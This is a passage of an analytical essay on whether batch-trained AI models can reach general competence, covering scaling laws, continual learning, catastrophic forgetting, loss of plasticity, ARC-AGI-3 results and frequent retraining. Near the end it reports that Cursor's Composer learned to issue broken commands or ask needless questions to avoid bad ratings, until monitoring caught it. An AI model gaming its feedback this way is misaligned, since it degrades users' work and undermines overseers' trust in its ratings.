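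The equation also assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that this fails when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the two errors to a power, which makes the effects interact. Patel's conclusion still holds, because equal loss requires an equal sum and so the formula for the saving stays the same. The exponents fitted in *Skaling* give savings of 2.6 to 8.6 times.

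An infinitely large model is far outside what researchers have tested. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla equation predicted loss less accurately the further it had to extrapolate. The original fit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* also covers only one family of architectures, trained on each piece of text once. Kim and colleagues trained their best single models on the same text 8 to 16 times, using a method that makes better use of it. Multiplying their factor of 5.17 by 8.5 gives a rough estimate of the combined saving from the two changes, about 44 times.

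A different training method could follow a different curve. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets, with unusually large adjustments to the weights at each step, in the hope that they would memorise less and generalise more like people. The essay presents this as speculation, and testing it would require an expensive experiment.

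Loss is also a poor measure of human skill. According to the same essay, even GPT-2, a small early model, appears to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most tasks. A calculation that holds loss constant therefore cannot show how much data a model needs to match a person's judgement or driving.

### How much of the gap each explanation covers

Prior knowledge probably explains most of the difference between the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive and the hundreds of thousands a machine needs. Counting the teenager's whole waking life reduces the ratio by a factor of about 4,700, though that treats an hour of playing with blocks as equal to an hour of driving. The best reason to think the algorithm matters too is that nobody has demonstrated a machine that can learn to drive after general experience like a child's.

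For language, a factor of 44 from larger models and better training would reduce a gap of 50,000 to 500,000 times to roughly 1,100 to 11,000 times. Some of the remaining gap must reflect different goals, since a language model learns many more facts, languages and professions than any person. But breadth cannot be the whole explanation if Patel is right that trained models still need examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill, because an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. The rest could come from people's evolved biases, a better learning algorithm or the senses, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

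The most useful missing measurement for the long tail is how new drivers and machines compare in rare situations that neither has encountered. Researchers could give a pretrained system 20 hours of driving, then test it in a simulator against teenagers with the same amount of practice, using both common and rare scenes. If the system matched the teenagers only on common scenes, more prior knowledge of the same kind would probably not be enough to close the gap on rare ones.

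## Whether batch training can reach general competence

General competence can mean the ability to do most of the tasks that people do today, or the ability to learn a new task unaided, from about as little experience as a person would need. A system trained on every existing job would have the first ability even if it could never learn another job, whereas a capable school-leaver has only the second. As Forethought notes, a trained physicist cannot easily switch to medicine, although the same ability to learn would have worked for either career.

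Batch training can produce the first ability in principle, because a developer can collect data on any task that already exists. The obstacles are cost and coverage. The second ability is harder to produce because it concerns tasks missing from the training data. A model with fixed weights can have it only if training has taught the model how to learn new tasks from its input.

The two abilities overlap, since many jobs require people to learn as they go. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of workers whose jobs were predictable enough to automate before modern AI. Other workers, including software engineers, every day face problems that are very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

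### A world too big to learn in advance

Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, presented the big world hypothesis in a 2023 talk. The research institute Amii (2023) summarises it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best possible behaviour. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supervised Javed and has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with him. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton argues that the hypothesis is obviously true because the world contains many other agents. Any agent has to use rough approximations, and it does best by fitting them to the part of the world it is in.

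Suppose an agent can remember 1,000 facts and the world has 1,000 towns, each with 1,000 facts that matter only there. If the agent moves to a random town every year, any fixed set of 1,000 facts will cover on average 0.1 per cent of what it needs. An agent that replaces its old facts with local ones after each move can cover everything it needs once it has learned them.

This example assumes that the towns have nothing in common. If they share most of their rules, a fixed agent can do much better. The example also shows only that something in the agent must change when it moves. This could be its weights or a set of notes that a fixed model reads before it acts.

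Sutton and Javed extend the argument to simulators, which they consider tiny compared with the world. Their interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt the result to real roads. Javed replied that engineers have to find and correct each mismatch between the simulator and the world. He would rather the agent learned its own simulator and corrected it from experience. That would save engineers work, but an agent in traffic would still have to encounter each mismatch before learning from it.

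To make the hypothesis precise, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes a test environment in which extra capacity never brings diminishing returns and the best agent of any finite size never stops learning. These properties are design requirements, so they are not evidence that real jobs have them.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, treat the agent as a program running inside the world it is trying to predict, so the world is always larger than the agent. They score the agent on "interactivity", which is high when its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Their experiments measure how much lower an agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it has stopped. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal in terms of interactivity, whatever its size. But interactivity rewards an agent for seeking out new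 things to learn, while a table-clearing robot is judged only on how well it clears tables, so the result does not show that such a robot needs to keep learning.

### Frozen skills in a changing world

Even a system large enough for its task can fail when the task changes. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay originally called "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", illustrates this with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first copied human games, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay generously assumes that a professional player has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to about 23 years of play. AlphaStar therefore needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

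AlphaStar reached the top league, where its win rate levelled off. Some leading players suspected that people in the league, which had only about 1,000 members worldwide, had played the program repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The essay acknowledges that this is anecdotal, but argues that a fixed program has the advantage over a person in a five-game match and would lose that advantage over 100 games in a month. When we say that someone can play StarCraft, we assume they can adjust to a strategy they have never seen, and a fixed program cannot adjust by learning.

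The argument is strongest where other people respond to what the system does, as in games, negotiation or fraud detection. It is weaker for work that changes slowly, such as folding towels, where a system could be useful for years without learning anything new.

The essay also argues that developers are unlikely ever to collect enough data, since there are few recordings of psychotherapy sessions, private negotiations or people using obscure factory tools. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. That estimate rests partly on the outdated claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

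### Covering common tasks one by one

Developers can train a model separately on each of the most common tasks instead of building a general learner. They pay experts to demonstrate a task, explain their reasoning and write criteria for judging results. Then they train the model on the task with reinforcement learning. According to Patel, data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings.

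The experts are necessary because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. Patel says a common method generates hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and the model will probably learn nothing until experts have shown it roughly what to do.

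Batch training is a very inefficient way to learn, but a company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If the data for a skill costs $10 million and people use the skill a billion times, the data costs one cent per use. If they use it only 10,000 times, it costs $1,000 per use. Developers can therefore afford to cover common tasks this way, but not rare ones.

Choosing tasks deliberately does cover the tail faster than waiting for them to turn up in random data. If task frequencies follow Zipf's law and a developer covers the K most common tasks, the share of work left uncovered is

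$$\text{uncovered share}\propto K^{-(\beta-1)}$$

With β = 2, cutting this share to a tenth requires covering 10 times as many tasks, whereas random sampling would need 100 times as much data. With β = 1.25, the figures are 10,000 times as many tasks and 100,000 times as much data. The calculation assumes that the developer can list the tasks in order of frequency and that each takes the same amount of work to cover. Rare tasks probably take more work, because fewer people know how to do them.

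Patel takes the rising revenue of AI companies as evidence that covering common tasks is very valuable. Covering them could give a system the first kind of general competence, at least for office work that experts can describe and check. It would not by itself give the system the second kind, since each new task would need its own experts and round of training.

### Training a model to learn from its input

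Although a model's weights are fixed during use, its internal state depends on everything in its input. If its training includes many tasks in which early examples help with later ones, gradient descent favours weights that use those examples, and the result is a fixed program that can learn from its input. Forethought considers in-context learning far more flexible and sample-efficient than training from scratch, though still weak in important ways.

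ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability with simple turn-based games on a screen. The system gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, who can solve all the games. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading AI model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September result used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every developer.

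This is strong evidence against the claim that batch-trained models cannot adapt to anything new. The foundation keeps the test games out of public view, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores. However, developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. A model may therefore have already learned how to explore such games, even if each test game is new to it. A model trained on enough kinds of exploration might cope with many kinds of novelty, but the scores don't show how much a task can differ from the training before the model fails.

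On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The model was the same in both tests, so how a system stores and retrieves its recent experience can matter a great deal. The higher figure is not comparable with the earlier scores on the Standard harness.

Performance in the games is weak evidence of competence at physical work. The games are turn-based, and everything the player can perceive is on the screen. A robot has to judge weight and friction while things keep moving, and it can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass. GPT-6 Astra itself failed almost all of RoboDojo's precision tasks. Working out what an unfamiliar object is for and learning to handle it seem to be separate problems, and the games test only something like the first.

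The games are also short compared with a job. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, someone who works 1,800 hours a year takes in 3.6 million words a year at work. A model could store them all, but it would need to find the relevant ones or rely on summaries, which may omit details that turn out to matter later. Forethought expects that learning a job in context will require a model to store its internal representations, a list of "thoughts" instead of words. It thinks this is likely to work but offers no measurements.

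Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context but argues that the weights must also be able to change. He gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are, who cannot walk at first but can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. The brain has to replace something that had been true for decades and that all its walking skill relied on. A model might need similar relearning if a robot's arm were replaced by one that moved differently. Nobody has shown whether a long enough context could achieve this without changing the weights.

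### Updating the weights during use

Continual learning has two well-known problems. In catastrophic forgetting, training on something new damages what a network has already learned, through the same interference that can make a narrow network lose rare tasks. In loss of plasticity, a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, even if it retains earlier learning.

Studies disagree about how serious forgetting is for language models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results, including a fall of about 2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge in one study and about 10 per cent in another. It also cites Kotha and colleagues (2024), who found that further training distorts how a model identifies its task rather than erasing its abilities. Some skills that seem lost may therefore be recoverable.

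The training method also affects how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, called on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. The advantage came from the on-policy data, not from other features such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

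*RL's Razor* (2025) found the same advantage when both methods performed equally well on the new task. Forgetting was lower whenever training kept the model's outputs close to the original ones. Training on data constructed to do this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), models that process images and text learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, without revisiting old data. They performed about as well as models trained on all the tasks together.

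These results suggest that forgetting is manageable for skills close to what a model can already do, but they are less reassuring for the long tail. A model learns from its own attempts only if some of them succeed, so it may need someone else's demonstrations to learn a truly unfamiliar skill. Training a model to copy demonstrations causes more forgetting than training it on its own attempts.

Researchers have studied loss of plasticity for longer in small networks. In experiments published in Nature in 2024, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of changing tasks made from images of handwritten digits. The networks tended to learn less well after extended training, and smaller ones deteriorated earlier. These results left open whether language models would have the same problem with real text.

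Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this with eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. They discarded the copy afterward so that Vietnamese was always new to the main model.

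Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest deteriorated from the first cycle onwards. The larger ones improved at first because the other languages helped them with Vietnamese, and the model with 83 million parameters began to deteriorate only after the seventh cycle. By then it had trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. Larger models began to deteriorate later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so a model ten times larger lasts less than ten times as long before it deteriorates.

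Models trained on a steady mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so a developer who keeps adding data to the same network may run into the problem even without deploying a model that learns in use. In batch training, the developer can simply start again with a new network, but a continual learner that did this would have to relearn everything. The models in the experiments were far smaller than the largest models, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find a single cause that would suggest a remedy.

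Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes that the system learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights would barely move when a new example arrives. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which he and his colleagues introduced in the Nature paper. That method regularly adds new units with random weights to restore the variety a network loses in training. Javed says companies could not apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one with them from the start. The two were describing their company's plans to an investor, and they have not yet shown that the cure works at the scale of a leading language model.

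The experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues also give some reason for caution, because the ordinary deep networks they tested struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks did better as they grew, but they can represent only straight-line relationships between input and output, so they could not replace the networks in a car or robot.

Even if both problems disappeared, continual learning would not guarantee fast learning. A car that updated its weights after every mile might still need hundreds of examples of badly towed vehicles before its behaviour changed. It would also be harder to certify, because each update would make it slightly different from the system whose safety record the company had measured.

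### Having AI researchers find a better algorithm

According to Patel, the leading AI companies are counting on more sample-efficient learning, the advance that Forethought predicts, to automate jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems. They would first automate AI research and then have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency.

In Forethought's account, the new algorithm could then learn most jobs from data that people can collect in a few months. If 1,000 workers in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience. A situation that one worker meets every 30 years would appear about ten times, and one that a worker meets every 3,000 years would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of appearing. A learner as good as a person should cope with some of the missing cases, since people do. Forethought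 guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

The argument holds only if an algorithm developed on computer tasks also works on physical ones. Forethought points out that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory. AI companies could do better than evolution by developing an algorithm on some tasks, testing it on very different ones and repeating this until the algorithm transfers.

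It concedes a good deal about the steps before that:

- A shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because developers may have to build training data for each part of the work.
- Present systems understand current methods from millions of human posts and programs. A newly invented method would have no such literature, so the systems might be worse at using it.
- Once AI is better than the best human experts, developers can no longer improve its data by paying those experts.
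- Companies may refuse to share recordings of their work, since this knowledge is often what gives them an advantage over competitors.

Forethought expects the second and third of these to slow progress without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time needed. It considers a shortage of computing power a more serious threat. Some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs, and if enough of them do, progress might not accelerate at all. Forethought is also unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, and relies on in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods as alternatives.

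Forethought's example of AlphaZero supports the claim that learning algorithms transfer between domains. It doesn't show that they can learn from little data, because the program had the exact rules of each game and could play as many practice games as it needed. Evolution is a better example, but animals evolved in a physical world where mistakes could be fatal, which favoured those that learned from few examples. Most mistakes in a data centre do little harm, so an algorithm that does well there may depend on being able to retry.

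Forethought's proposed test on unfamiliar tasks would catch some of these failures. But most of the tasks would still be digital, and a few physical ones could easily miss the rare situations that matter most. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that AI companies used to pursue general intelligence but have converged on coding and AI research. In what he describes as almost the default story of AI progress, general superintelligence soon follows. Success in these two fields would be weak evidence of competence elsewhere, because computers can quickly check much of the work in both.

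The plan is also somewhat circular, because it relies on systems that are weak where data is scarce to make discoveries about which no data exists. This problem can be overcome if the research needs only many small improvements to known ideas, or if the systems can run enough experiments to make up for learning slowly. Patel leaves the question open. If the plan works, batch training will have led to general competence only indirectly, by producing systems that develop its replacement.

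### How quickly and how locally a system must adapt

Batch training becomes more like continual learning when a company frequently retrains its model on usage data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor records which suggestions users accept, trains new versions of Tab on this data, and releases them throughout the day. Cursor says most other providers release a new model every few months.

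Cursor does something similar with Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. According to a summary on daily.dev, it releases a new version every five hours. The share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also learned to issue broken commands or ask unnecessary questions to avoid bad ratings. Cursor says it noticed this through monitoring and changed how it scored the model. A car that learned from its passengers' reactions could develop worse habits if nobody monitored it.

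Javed counts Cursor's models as examples of continual learning, though inefficient ones. If so, the dispute is partly about speed. Suppose a fraction h of what a job requires changes each day, and the developer retrains the model every τ days. Nothing is out of date just after retraining, and about hτ is out of date just before the next, so the average is

$$\text{out-of-date share}\approx\frac{h\tau}{2}$$

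If 0.1 per cent of a job changes each day, a model retrained every 90 days will be out of date on an average of 4.5 per cent of the job. Retraining every five hours reduces that average to 0.01 per cent. For many jobs, a system retrained this often could keep up with a changing world about as well as one that learns continuously.

The estimate assumes that each round of retraining includes enough data on every change. That is plausible for changes that affect many users, such as a new version of a programming language, but not for lessons that apply only to one user or setting. If one client wants receipts filed by date and another by project, the pooled data contains both habits, and a shared model can follow the right one only if its input identifies the client. Javed would prefer to teach his own copy of a model without competing with 100,000 other people's preferences.

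A separate copy for each customer would have far less data to learn from. A firm that made 1,000 requests a day would take about 1,100 years to produce as many as Tab receives in one day. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but a single household or small business will never supply as much data as current training methods need. Learning local lessons therefore requires either in-context learning or a much more sample-efficient way to update weights.

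Some lessons are local and needed within minutes. The second Waymo car in Phoenix hit the backwards pickup only minutes after the first, so even a five-hour cycle would have been too slow. A warning from the first car might have prevented the second collision if the second car could take "the pickup ahead is not following its tow truck" as input and revise its prediction without changing its weights.
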